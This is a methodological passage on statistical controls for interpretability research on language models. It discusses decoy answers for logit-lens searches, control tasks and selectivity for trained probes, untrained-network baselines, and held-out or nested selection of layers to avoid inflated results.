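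As mentioned earlier, these decoys rarely use the question's own numbers, and this can matter a lot. In one test problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, 4 yogurts cost $5, and the question is what he spends in 30 days. The reference solution is 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75. When numbers from the question can serve as inputs, the search only has to find 60 and 15 in the hidden states before the answer. Now take a three-step solution from another problem in the dataset: 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39, 39 × 10 = 390. The yogurt question contains only one of its inputs, the 5. The search would have to find 22, 17, 39 and 10 in a suitable order, which makes the test roughly twice as long for the decoy.

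The first step of the search may create another mismatch. It checks that the final answer is among the ten highest-ranked tokens at the position where the model answers. The correct solution always passes when the model answers the problem correctly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't state whether a decoy solution has to pass the same check with its own final result. If it does, a decoy that ends in 390 would need 390 to be among the top ten tokens where the model answers 75, and most decoys would fail before the search reached any intermediate steps.

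Excluding the question's numbers removes the first mismatch, because the search then has to find every input in the hidden states for both correct solutions and decoys. In the GPT-2 Small model, the search still finds a correct solution in 65% of correctly answered problems. The null rate under this stricter rule can't be higher than the 2% to 8% measured under the looser one. Most of these detections are therefore probably real, unless the decoys were rejected because of the check on the final answer.

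In the other three models, excluding the question's numbers lowers the rate from 65–71% to 8–17%. These models generally store the results of steps but not the inputs, so they would fail under the strict rule even if they computed every step. The drop therefore doesn't show that the earlier detections were accidental. But the loose rule favours correct solutions and the strict rule misses nearly everything, so neither gives a fair comparison for these models.

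Decoy solutions built from the question's own numbers would provide a false-positive rate. For the yogurt problem, one decoy is 4 × 30 = 120, 120 ÷ 5 = 24, 24 × 2 = 48, which is wrong but, like the correct solution, requires only two intermediate results (120 and 24). Suppose the search found the correct solution in 65% of problems for some model. If it also found decoys in 40% of problems, the corrected rate would be 42%. If it found them in 10%, the corrected rate would be 61%. Either rate would still support the main finding, but the lower one would mean that the model represents the correct intermediate results in less than half of the problems.

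Dilgren and Wiegreffe also ran the search on problems that the models got wrong, and found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of them. These items don't have the problem of mismatched numbers, but using this result as a null rate would be too pessimistic, because a model can do the first steps correctly and go wrong at the end. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks, finishes with $100, and the model must find what she started with. The model computed 5 × 8 = 40, then added it to 100 instead of subtracting it, and answered 140. The search still found the complete correct solution, because 60 was among the ten highest-ranked tokens at the answer position.

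So a complete match does not mean that the model used the matched solution to reach its answer, even when most of the steps are real. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also check individual steps by editing the prompt, which requires no decoys.

### Final answers that appear before the reasoning

Zahedi and colleagues used the same kind of any-site search to test whether a lens can read the model's final answer, rather than an intermediate value, before the model has written any reasoning. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions with the instruction to think step by step, and kept the 258 that it answered correctly. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the first reasoning token. A thirty-token question has more than a thousand such sites.

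They used distractors as decoys, meaning plausible wrong answers of the same kind. For science questions, they used the dataset's wrong options, such as "created" where the answer was "destroyed". For questions about countries, they used another capital or country, and for true-or-false deductions, another truth value. For puzzles about the order or state of several objects, they used another object named in the prompt. When a question had several distractors, they scored the one that the lens ranked highest.

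| Question type | Items | Right answer ranked first (logit lens, J-lens) | Highest-ranked distractor ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of one fact | 80 | 89%, 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop | 44 | 39%, 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps in series | 73 | 53%, 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering puzzles | 61 | 7%, 5% | 16–20% |

For the first three types, the null rate is low despite the size of the search, probably because top-1 is a strict criterion, so the correction hardly changes the results. With a null rate of 5%, the 92% for retrieval stays at about 92%, and the 39% for multi-hop questions becomes 36%. The true null rates may be even lower, because scoring the highest-ranked of several distractors makes the test stricter than necessary.

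In the ordering puzzles, the lenses rank the right answer first in three or four of 61 puzzles and a wrong one first in ten to twelve. The same choice therefore gives a negative corrected rate, −19% if we put 5% and 20% into the formula. This may simply be because there are more wrong answers than right ones, rather than because the model leans towards a wrong answer before it starts reasoning. If a puzzle has three other objects, and the lens ranks each of them first in 6% of puzzles, about as often as the right one, then at least one of the three will come first in up to 18%. The figures are therefore what we would expect from a lens that can't tell the right object from the others. A direct comparison would need the rate for a single distractor picked at random.

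The distractors in the ordering puzzles appear in the prompt, while a wrong capital in a retrieval question usually doesn't. The lens may therefore show the ordering distractors because it is repeating the question. This could explain part of the difference between 5% and 20%, so the difference doesn't show that the search itself is noisier on ordering puzzles.

For the multi-hop questions, I would want a more demanding decoy than an unrelated capital. These questions ask for a fact, such as the capital, about the country where a celebrity was born. If the celebrity is closely associated with that capital, a lens might show the city without the model having worked out the country. An unrelated capital would not reveal this. Zahedi and colleagues avoid the problem in their illustrative example, which asks for the capital of the country containing the Sydney Opera House. The landmark is associated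 with Sydney, but the J-lens shows "Canberra". Using a famous city other than the capital as a decoy would extend this check to all the questions about capitals.

### Swapping whole lists of tokens

Brauer and colleagues look for intermediate values in meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, that they add between a question and the point where the model has to answer. The filler makes two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer more accurately. One task is to add the atomic numbers of two elements without writing anything down. For tungsten and carbon, the intermediate values are 74 and 6.

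To read these values, they apply the logit lens to the filler tokens in the second half of the layers. They subtract each token's average probability across examples, to remove tokens that are always common, and then sum the remaining scores over all sites. With 50 dots, this covers about 1,600 sites, but an accidental hit at one site contributes little because they sum the scores instead of accepting a hit at any site. They then list the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each example. They either check directly whether the intermediate values are at the top of this list or give the list, without the question, to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the first model was thinking about.

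As a control, they give the judge the list from a different example of the same task, model and filler type, then score its guesses against the original example's values. The table covers DeepSeek V3 with ten dots as filler and shows how often the first two guesses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger of two judges, contained the right values.

| Task | Own list | Another example's list |
|---|---|---|
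| One retrieved number plus a given number | 92.9% | 1.1% |
| Two retrieved numbers | 82.4% | 0.0% |
| Name of a chemical element | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| Name of a capital | 86.2% | 0.5% |

The results for Kimi K2 are similar. Even with ten guesses and a prompt that told the judge to expect a chemical element, swapped lists never gave more than 5.5%.

Swapping lists between examples uses other examples' values as decoys. It shows that the judge doesn't succeed by guessing common answers, and that its success depends on differences between the lists. It also tests the whole procedure, including the judge, unlike looking up a few wrong numbers in each list.

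However, a swap replaces everything specific to the problem at once. The list for a question about neptunium and boron contains 93 and 5, and also "Np", "Neptune" and the Chinese word for boron. A judge that knows the periodic table could infer the atomic numbers from those words, even if the first model had never retrieved them. Swapping the list removes both the words and the numbers, so we can't tell from the near-zero rates whether the judge read the numbers in the original list or inferred them.

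Brauer and colleagues test this separately by replacing the two correct numbers in each list with random integers and leaving the rest unchanged. Pooled over all types of filler, the judge still names both correct numbers in 39% of examples for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2, compared with 82% and 90% for the full lists. Treating 39% and 28% as null rates gives corrected rates of about 71% and 86%. These may still be somewhat too high, because the random integers could mislead the judge, which might name the correct numbers more often if they were just missing.

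They also removed all the words and left only numbers. The judge's success rate then fell to 36% for DeepSeek V3 and 73% for Kimi K2, almost exactly the rates at which both numbers were already the top two in the list. For DeepSeek V3, more than half of the judge's success therefore depends on context. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge uses the surrounding words to select among candidates in the list. That is plausible for most examples, but the 39% result shows that the judge can also find the answer when the candidates are gone.

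Swapping lists is also a weak test of whether the search can distinguish an intermediate value from other quantities in the same problem. When a single retrieved number was not at the top of the list, the number given in the prompt was at the top in 39% to 69% of cases, depending on the filler. A decoy named in the prompt would therefore have had a much higher null rate than the 1% from swapped lists.

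The evidence is clearer for a task in which the model solves a chain of equations with made-up variable names, so that there are no helpful words in the list. In one example, the values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, where 50 is given in the prompt and 129 is the answer. Brauer and colleagues look for the third value in the chain, here 79. The third value is among the top two numbers in 82% of examples and the starting value in only 2%, so copying from the prompt is an unlikely explanation. When the third value isn't at the top, the next one in the chain usually is.

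They did not test wrong results computed from the same numbers, such as 3 × 50 = 150 where the equation requires 2 × 50. Since they released the lists of 50 tokens for each example, other researchers could score such decoys without rerunning the models.

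## Control tasks for trained probes

A trained probe can score well even if the model has done no reasoning. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the U.S. state from the model's hidden states on questions like the one about Dallas. If several training questions mention Dallas, the probe can learn to map hidden states that encode the name "Dallas" to the label "Texas". It will then predict "Texas" for a new question about Dallas, even if the model never retrieved "Texas", because the probe's weights store the link between city and state. The hidden state only needs to encode the city's name.

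Decoy values don't expose this problem, because a probe that has memorised the right states will rank the decoys low. The researcher needs to know how well the same probe would do on labels the model can't have computed.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech (one of 45 tags, such as noun or adverb) from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learnt these tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

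They trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and defined selectivity as the difference:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
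| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but differ by up to 29 points on the control task. The largest probe's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since it does nearly as well on meaningless tags. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe, which researchers often choose because it seems too simple to learn much itself, gets 71% of the random tags right.

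A probe can have low selectivity even when the hidden states often encode the property, so selectivity doesn't estimate how often they do. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on ELMo to predict which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on its control, a selectivity of −0.7. ELMo may still encode a lot of grammar, but this probe's accuracy isn't evidence that it does.

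*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that doesn't require tuning the probe's size. It scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, so labels that the probe has to memorise take more bits than labels that follow a pattern. Computing this score at every layer and reporting only the best one still introduces selection bias.

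### Building a control task for intermediate values

In a two-hop question, the starting entity takes the place of the word. The researcher assigns each city or landmark a random country and uses the same country in every question that mentions that entity. A probe trained on these labels has to identify the entity and map it to its assigned country, so its accuracy on new questions measures memorisation.

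Shuffling the countries across questions is a different control. Two questions about the same landmark will then usually have different labels, so the probe has no rule to learn, and its accuracy on the training questions shows how far it can overfit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal.

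On held-out questions, however, a probe trained on shuffled labels should perform at about chance level. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such control probes for three synthetic tasks. Their mean accuracy stayed within 0.25 percentage points of the baselines, which were 50.0%, 24.2% and 17.7%. Subtracting this control's accuracy is therefore nearly the same as subtracting chance, and it doesn't correct for what the real probe memorised about particular entities. Researchers use the word "selectivity" for both versions of the control comparison, so a reader has to check which labels the control probe learnt.

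The random labels should also be as unevenly distributed as the real ones. Hewitt and Liang ensured this by drawing tags in proportion to their actual frequency. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes vision-language models for the answer to multiple-choice questions, instead gave each question a random letter from A to D with equal probability. But among the 191 real answers, 71 are A and only 23 are D. A probe that always answered A would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the random ones, so it would have a selectivity of 12 points without reading anything from the model. The paper reports more than 25 points at one token position, which this can't explain, and less than 10 at another, which it can. (The paper also concludes that the second position carries no information about the answer.)

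### When training and test questions share entities

Accuracy on fixed random values depends on how many starting entities appear in both training and test questions. If a share $s$ of the test questions have a starting entity that the probe saw in training, and chance accuracy is $c$, the highest accuracy it can expect is

$$s + (1-s)\,c.$$

Suppose the researcher in the invented example replaces the lens with a linear probe. They train one at each of the 320 sites on another 1,000 questions and test it on the original 200. Half of the test questions have a starting entity that also occurs in training, and all 50 countries are equally common, so $c$ is 2% and the ceiling is 51%. At one site the control probe reaches 20%, which corresponds to about 38% on the 100 questions with entities seen in training and 2% on the other 100.

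If the training and test sets shared no entities, the control probe would score about 2% at a typical site, however well it memorised. Low control accuracy can therefore mean either that the probe memorises little or that memorising didn't help on this test set. Either is fine for detecting a reasoning step, because the real probe is scored on the same test set and can't benefit from memorised entities either.

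Splitting the data by starting entity is therefore the simplest protection. If that leaves too few questions, the researcher can report the real accuracy separately for questions with new entities. An accuracy of 60% on those questions would mean memorised entities explain little of the overall result, while 25% would mean they explain most of it.

The right unit for splitting examples between training and test sets depends on the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) train probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning. Hidden states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so they test each probe only on questions whose chains were not used to train it.

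### Searching the control as well

Suppose the best of the 320 real probes in the invented example reaches 62%. The control probe at the same site reaches 20%, so the selectivity is 42 points. But this comparison favors the real probe, because the researcher picked the site where the real probe did best. The best control probe, at a different site, reaches 27%, so the margin between the best real probe and the best control probe is 35 points.

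Selectivity at the chosen site corrects for the probe's capacity but not for the search. To correct for both, the researcher has to search the control task over the same sites and compare maximum with maximum. Let $A_m$ and $C_m$ be the real and control accuracies at site $m$, and let $m^*$ be the site with the highest real accuracy. Then

$$\max_m A_m - \max_m C_m \;\le\; A_{m^*} - C_{m^*} \;\le\; \max_m\,(A_m - C_m).$$

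The left inequality holds because the control accuracy at $m^*$ can't exceed the control's maximum. The right one holds because $m^*$ is one of the sites searched.

The right-hand side is what a researcher reports after choosing the site with the highest selectivity. This is still selection, even though selectivity includes a control. It favours sites where the real probe scored high by chance or the control probe scored low by chance.

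Suppose the real probes only memorise, so real and control probes both have an expected accuracy of 20% at every site. With 200 test questions, each accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the difference between two accuracies has a standard deviation of 4 points. If all 320 sites are independent, the three quantities have the following averages.

| Reported quantity (invented example) | Average when the real probes only memorise |
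|---|---|
| Best real accuracy minus best control accuracy | 0 points |
| Selectivity at the site with the best real accuracy | 8 points |
| Highest selectivity at any site | 12 points |

A researcher who chooses the site by selectivity can still correct for the search. They can draw a second set of random values, treat it as the real task, and find its highest selectivity against the first set across all sites.

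Ranking sites by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Control accuracy drops from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second, probably because word identity is easier to read from the first. So a researcher has to measure control accuracy separately at each site.

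*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same issue as an objection to control tasks, questioning the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real tags, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the probe learns comparatively little by itself. This weakens selectivity as a way of ranking types of probe. It matters less for comparing maxima, because both searches use the same probe on the same hidden states.

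The 35-point gap in the invented example probably underestimates the real probe's advantage at its best site. The control probes have similar accuracies at many sites, so the highest of them can be well above the expected accuracy by chance. With an expected accuracy of 20% everywhere and 80 effective sites, the best one would reach about 27% by chance alone. Real accuracy usually peaks in a few layers, so fewer sites compete for the maximum and chance adds less to the 62%. The true margin is therefore likely to be between 35 and 42 points. Comparing maxima is still the right way to test whether the search found anything at all, because chance would raise both maxima equally if the real task added nothing.

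A single control run gives only one maximum, which depends partly on chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* repeats its whole procedure on shuffled labels 200 times for each layer. This gives each layer its own null distribution, but judging the best layer requires the null distribution of the maximum over layers. A permutation test of the whole search provides it.

### A control for every layer and every hop

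Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, publish the control for a whole grid. They train small transformers on prompts that list the links of a 16-node cycle in random order. The model has to name the node that is a given number of hops from a starting node, and each node on the way is an intermediate value with a known answer. Some of the models are looped, meaning they run the same block of layers several times.

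One study trains a linear probe for each layer and hop on 4,000 prompts and tests it on 1,000 others, with five queries per prompt. For every combination of layer and hop, it reports selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy minus that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. A node counts as readable at a layer if selectivity there is at least 0.5. In a looped model that runs a block of four layers eight times, successive nodes become readable a few layers apart. In an ordinary 32-layer model that also solves the task, the nodes of a four-hop path all become readable within the same few layers near the top.

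Shuffled labels are enough here because every prompt contains a new random cycle. The node after Node 3 changes from prompt to prompt, so the probe cannot memorise a fixed link between starting node and intermediate node.

Sesodia and colleagues also report that the shuffled-label probes never exceed 19% accuracy at any layer and hop, where chance is 1/16, or about 6%. Their threshold for counting a node as readable, a selectivity of 0.5, requires at least 50% accuracy on the real labels, so every readable node is at least 31 points above the best control probe. The correction matters more for weak results. In one training run of another looped model, the second and third nodes, which they don't count as readable, peak at selectivities of 0.33 and 0.30, so their margins over the best control could be as small as 14 and 11 points.

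The 19% is well above the maximum of 7% to 8% that the best-site formula would predict with 5,000 test queries, where the standard deviation at chance level is about 0.3 points. This may be because hidden states for the same node resemble each other, so a probe trained on shuffled labels tends to give them all the same answer. That answer is then right for the whole group or for none of it, and getting three of the 16 groups right by chance would give 18.75%. If so, adding test queries would not reduce the effect, and the only way to measure it is to run the control.

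### Shuffled labels in the hidden Markov model study

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) use shuffled labels in a setting where this control is less informative. They give language models sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process in which an unobserved state changes over time and produces a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each unobserved state, given the symbols so far. The team trains linear probes to read these probabilities from the hidden states of Qwen-3-1.7B.

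To check that a linear probe couldn't fit just any target, one can shuffle the probabilities used as training labels, refit the probe with the same settings, and score it on test examples with the correct labels. Shuffling keeps the overall distribution of the labels but breaks their connection to the hidden states, so a good score would reveal a fault in the procedure.

But the probe might also do part of the calculation itself, which this test can't detect. The target probabilities depend only on the symbols so far, and a probe could approximate them from recent symbols that the hidden state still contains. Shuffling breaks the link to those symbols too, so the probe would do poorly on the control in either case. Two results from Dai and colleagues give some reason to suspect that the probe does part of the calculation. When it could use 243 directions of the hidden state, it recovered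 the probabilities almost perfectly from layer 1 of 28 onwards, although the model has done little computation by layer 1. In one setting, the probe did well in the first three layers, but replacing the hidden states there did not steer the model's prediction.

### Untrained networks as a second control

A network with random weights hasn't learnt to compute any intermediate step, so anything a probe reads from it must come from the input or from the probe's own training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses such networks to test interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, so some seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

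The paper repeats this with a randomly initialised BERT language model and 300 sentences from film reviews. It averages the hidden states over each sentence, extracts the main directions of variation at each layer, and tests whether each direction correlates with positive or negative sentiment. Some combinations of layer and direction pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple comparisons and says these correlations probably wouldn't survive one. But a simple probe on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on, and correcting for the number of layers wouldn't necessarily remove that result.

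The probe succeeds because an untrained network still preserves information about its input. Each token starts as its own random vector, and random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they are easy to tell apart. The layers only add to these vectors, so part of the original remains even in the last layer. A review containing "terrible" therefore has recognisably different hidden states, and the probe can learn from its training examples that this difference goes with negative reviews.

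*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares each trained model with 100 randomised versions of itself on three tasks.

| Task and model | Trained model compared with randomised versions |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | No layer is significantly better, although all beat guessing by a wide margin |
| Part of speech, BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160m | The final layers are significantly better |

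The geography task is the closest to detecting a bridge entity. For this task, the paper randomised only the layers and kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. A linear probe on these embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates, and one applied after all the random layers still explained about 38%.

This points to a gap in Hewitt and Liang's control. If the embeddings of Texan cities resemble each other, a probe can work out "Texas" for a city it never saw in training, even when the data is split by entity. Giving each city a random state means that similar cities no longer share a label, so control accuracy is low and selectivity is high. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Here it does, but the information came with the city's name, and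 the model didn't have to retrieve it for the question. A researcher looking for a reasoning step should therefore randomise the layers and keep the trained embeddings.

Comparing only with an untrained network can also understate what a trained layer contributes. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, so the probe on the untrained network probably relied more on memorizing individual words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a layer that doesn't beat random networks may still contain the information.

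The comparison is easiest to interpret when the intermediate value can't be read directly from the input. In the path-following task of Sesodia and colleagues, finding the next node requires looking up a link that changes with every prompt. Probe accuracy on an untrained looped model stayed within 0.8 points of chance at every layer and hop tested, so almost all of the trained model's accuracy must come from what it learnt. Probes on an untrained network may do much better than chance on questions about cities and countries, so the comparison has to include that network's best site. In the invented example, the researcher would search all 320 sites in each randomised network and compare the 62% with the highest accuracy in each.

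## Choosing the site on some items and scoring it on others

Decoys and control tasks leave the search unchanged and measure how often it succeeds by chance. Under the best-site rule, researchers can instead avoid the inflation by choosing the site on some items and scoring it only on others.

### A single split

The researcher divides the items into a selection set $A$ and a test set $B$, computes each site's hit rate on $A$, and picks the site with the highest rate. They report that site's hit rate on $B$. In the invented example, each set has 100 questions. At the best of the 320 sites, the lens finds the bridge country in 52% of the selection questions. It finds the country there in 46% of the test questions, and decoy countries in 1%. Correcting for the decoys gives (0.46 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or 45%.

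Let $\theta_m$ be the true rate at site $m$, meaning the rate over all questions of the kind that the test set represents, and let $\hat m$ be the site chosen on $A$. The choice depends only on the questions in $A$, so the questions in $B$ are a fresh sample for that site, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_B(\hat m)\,\big|\,\hat m\big] = \theta_{\hat m}.$$

The 46% is therefore an unbiased estimate for the chosen site, no matter how many sites the researcher searched. The 52% is biased upward, because a site is more likely to be chosen if chance raised its score on $A$.

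But the chosen site may not be the best one. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_B(\hat m)\big] \;\le\; \max_m \theta_m \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_A(\hat m)\big].$$

The left inequality holds because no site has a true rate above the maximum. The right one holds because the site chosen on $A$ scores at least as high there as the site with the highest true rate. Suppose the two best sites have true rates of 50% and 47%. With 100 selection questions, each measured rate has a standard deviation of about five points, so if the two vary independently, the worse site scores higher about a third of the time. Choosing it lowers the true rate by only three points, and a much worse site is far less likely to be chosen.

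These inequalities describe averages over many possible splits. In a single split, the drop from 52% to 46% has a standard error of about seven points, so it is a poor estimate of the inflation. The test score can also be higher than the selection score. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which picks one probing layer per language model, reports a lower score on a separate test split for nine of 12 models and a slightly higher one for the other three. The average gap was 4.3% of the score and the largest was 14.1%. Using any of the three best layers would have changed no model's score by more than 0.015.

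### Repeating the split

The result of a single split depends on which questions land in which half. A researcher can reduce this dependence by repeating the procedure on, for example, 200 random splits and reporting the mean or median test score. Because the splits reuse the same questions, their scores are not independent, and the spread of the scores is not a standard error. Different splits may also select different sites, in which case the reported score measures how well the search works. To support a claim about one site, the researcher also needs to report how many splits selected it.

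Another version divides the items into a few folds and uses each in turn as the test set. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses three folds and 12 layers per model. For each test fold, it takes the layer with the best mean accuracy on the other two. Accuracy at the overall peak was only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher than with held-out selection, depending on the task. An earlier version of the analysis had searched more layers in deeper models, which alone could have made larger models look better. With held-out selection, the inflation did not consistently grow with depth.

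Some researchers split by random seed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects vectors into a model's hidden states and tests whether a probe can locate them. It picks the probe's layer on two seeds and scores the probe at that layer on a third. This removes luck from a particular run, but removes luck in the items only if each seed also draws new items.

### Nested cross-validation for probes

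A trained probe needs training items as well as selection and test items. Nested cross-validation lets every item serve in all of these roles without letting any item influence the choice of the probe that scores it. With five folds, the researcher:

1. sets one fold aside for testing;
2. trains a probe at each candidate site on three of the other four folds, scores it on the fourth, and rotates through all four;
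3. picks the site with the highest mean score and retrains its probe on all four folds;
4. scores this probe on the fold set aside;
5. repeats the procedure for the other test folds and pools the scores.

For the 320 sites of the invented example, this takes 6,400 probe fits plus five final ones.

Ordinary cross-validation does not separate choosing the site from scoring it. Each probe is scored on items left out of its training, but a researcher who reports the site with the best cross-validated score is using the same scores to choose the site and to evaluate it.

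The inner loop keeps only the choices made inside it from inflating the score. Mehrafarin and Konstas use it to choose the strength of the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, and so does *From Behavior to Mechanism*. If a reader then picked the best layer from the resulting scores, that layer's score would still be inflated.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) chose the layer inside the cross-validation loop. They studied whether Qwen3-8B has already decided to speak or stay silent in a group conversation before it writes its reasoning. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.66, barely above the 0.63 of a classifier that saw only the text. After the reasoning, it was 0.98. They don't report how much higher the scores would have been without nesting, but choosing the layer on the same items used for scoring could easily have inflated a gap as small as 0.03 enough to look like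 an early decision.

### When the two sets share entities or wording

The argument for the 46% depends on the test questions being independent of the selection questions, and after a random split they often aren't. Suppose France is the bridge country in 12 of the 200 questions, and at one site the lens shows "France" whenever a question is about Europe. A random split puts about six of these questions in each half, so the spurious hits make the site more likely to be selected and also raise its test score.

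Shared wording can do the same. Researchers often generate questions from templates such as "The capital of the country where X was born is", and the words around X may make some answers easier to detect at a particular site. If all questions use one template, the held-out score applies only to that template.

Splitting by starting entity, which protects against probes that memorise, is therefore not enough. The researcher should also keep all questions with the same bridge country or template on the same side of the split. This can require discarding many questions. If every entity appears in every template, and the researcher divides both in half, they can choose the site on half of the entities in half of the templates and test it on the other entities in the other templates. They have to discard the mixed combinations, which are half of the questions. Many studies group their items along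 only one dimension. *Character Information in Language Models* groups them by the word in the question, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) groups them by question, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps paired examples in the same fold.

To check for leakage, the researcher can run the procedure with both a random split and a grouped one. If the score falls from 46% to 30% when the halves share no entities, that suggests shared entities produced much of the higher score, though the new entities might also be harder. For probes, the control task that gives each entity a fixed random label can distinguish these explanations by measuring how much the probe memorised. For a lens, a high decoy rate at the chosen site is a warning sign of leakage.

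Mendi and Bent found that a probe trained on short, reconstructed conversations performed near chance on full ones, even though the decision was also readable in those after the reasoning. Testing on more short conversations would not have revealed this. They also note that many of their examples of staying silent came from ordinary dialogue, while the examples of speaking came from constructed scenarios, so a probe could learn to tell the sources apart rather than detect the decision. No random split can fix this, because the shortcut would work equally well in both halves. They dealt with it by evaluating probes within groups of similar scenarios.

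### Measured inflation in EEG models

Direct measurements of this inflation are rare. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured it in models of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. The layer search is the same as for language models. They fitted a linear probe at each internal stage of pretrained and randomly initialised versions of six models, on three benchmarks, which gave 36 combinations. For each one, they compared the best test score at any stage with the test score at the stage that scored best on validation data.

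When the stage was chosen on validation data, its test score was 0.034 lower on average than the best stage's, and up to 0.191 lower. The scores are AUCs on two benchmarks and accuracies on the third. The difference can't be negative, because no stage can beat the best test score. It also somewhat overstates the inflation, because the best stage's true score probably lies between the two test scores.

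The published values differ widely between benchmarks, averaging 0.075 for detecting Alzheimer's disease but only 0.016 and 0.011 for two benchmarks on imagined movement. The Alzheimer's test set has only 159 five-second recordings, from four people. Recordings from the same person resemble each other, so the effective sample is even smaller, and the stage that works best for the people in the validation set may really be worse for others. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because one of the movement benchmarks has only two test subjects. Scores on that benchmark are close to chance at every stage, so choosing a different stage changes little.

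Researchers often use layer-by-layer probes to argue that an intermediate layer holds more information than the last one. If they pick the layer by its test score and the last layer is among the candidates, the chosen layer can never score lower than the last. Jeon and colleagues found that in nine of the 36 combinations they tested, an intermediate stage's apparent advantage became a disadvantage of more than 0.01 when they chose the stage on validation data instead. For LuMamba on the Alzheimer's benchmark, the difference went from +0.006 to −0.139.

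In 11 combinations, the intermediate stage kept its advantage. The largest advantage was +0.202, for the team's own model on one of the movement benchmarks. But the same model with random weights had an advantage of +0.183, so most of the +0.202 came from the model's architecture rather than its training. Held-out selection removes the effect of the search, but the controls from the previous section are still needed to interpret any remaining advantage.

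### Selected and held-out scores for demographic identity

Robbani compares selected and held-out scores in the language model Mistral-7B. The target is demographic identity, not a reasoning step. Each prompt describes a survey respondent by two attributes, such as race and religion. At each location in the model, Robbani measures the distances between the vectors for different groups and correlates them with how differently those groups answered real surveys. Of the 1,089 candidate locations, 1,024 are attention heads, which move information between tokens.

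To correct for the search, Robbani chooses the head on three prompt templates and scores it on a fourth. Separately, Robbani chooses the head on half of the groups and scores it on the other half, using 200 random splits. The table shows the correlations for the best head.

| Attributes | Selected and scored on the same data | Held-out template | Split halves (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
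| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Held-out selection lowers the correlation by 0.05 to 0.24. The weakest result falls the most, to less than half of its selected value on split halves. Some of the drop is not inflation, because the selected values use vectors averaged over all four templates, which are probably less noisy than vectors from a single template.

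The two corrections guard against different chance advantages. Holding out a template leaves the groups the same, so a head whose distances happen to fit those groups keeps its advantage. An advantage due to wording survives the split-half procedure, which uses the same templates in both halves. The two procedures disagree by up to 0.11, possibly because neither separates both groups and templates, and neither is consistently stricter.

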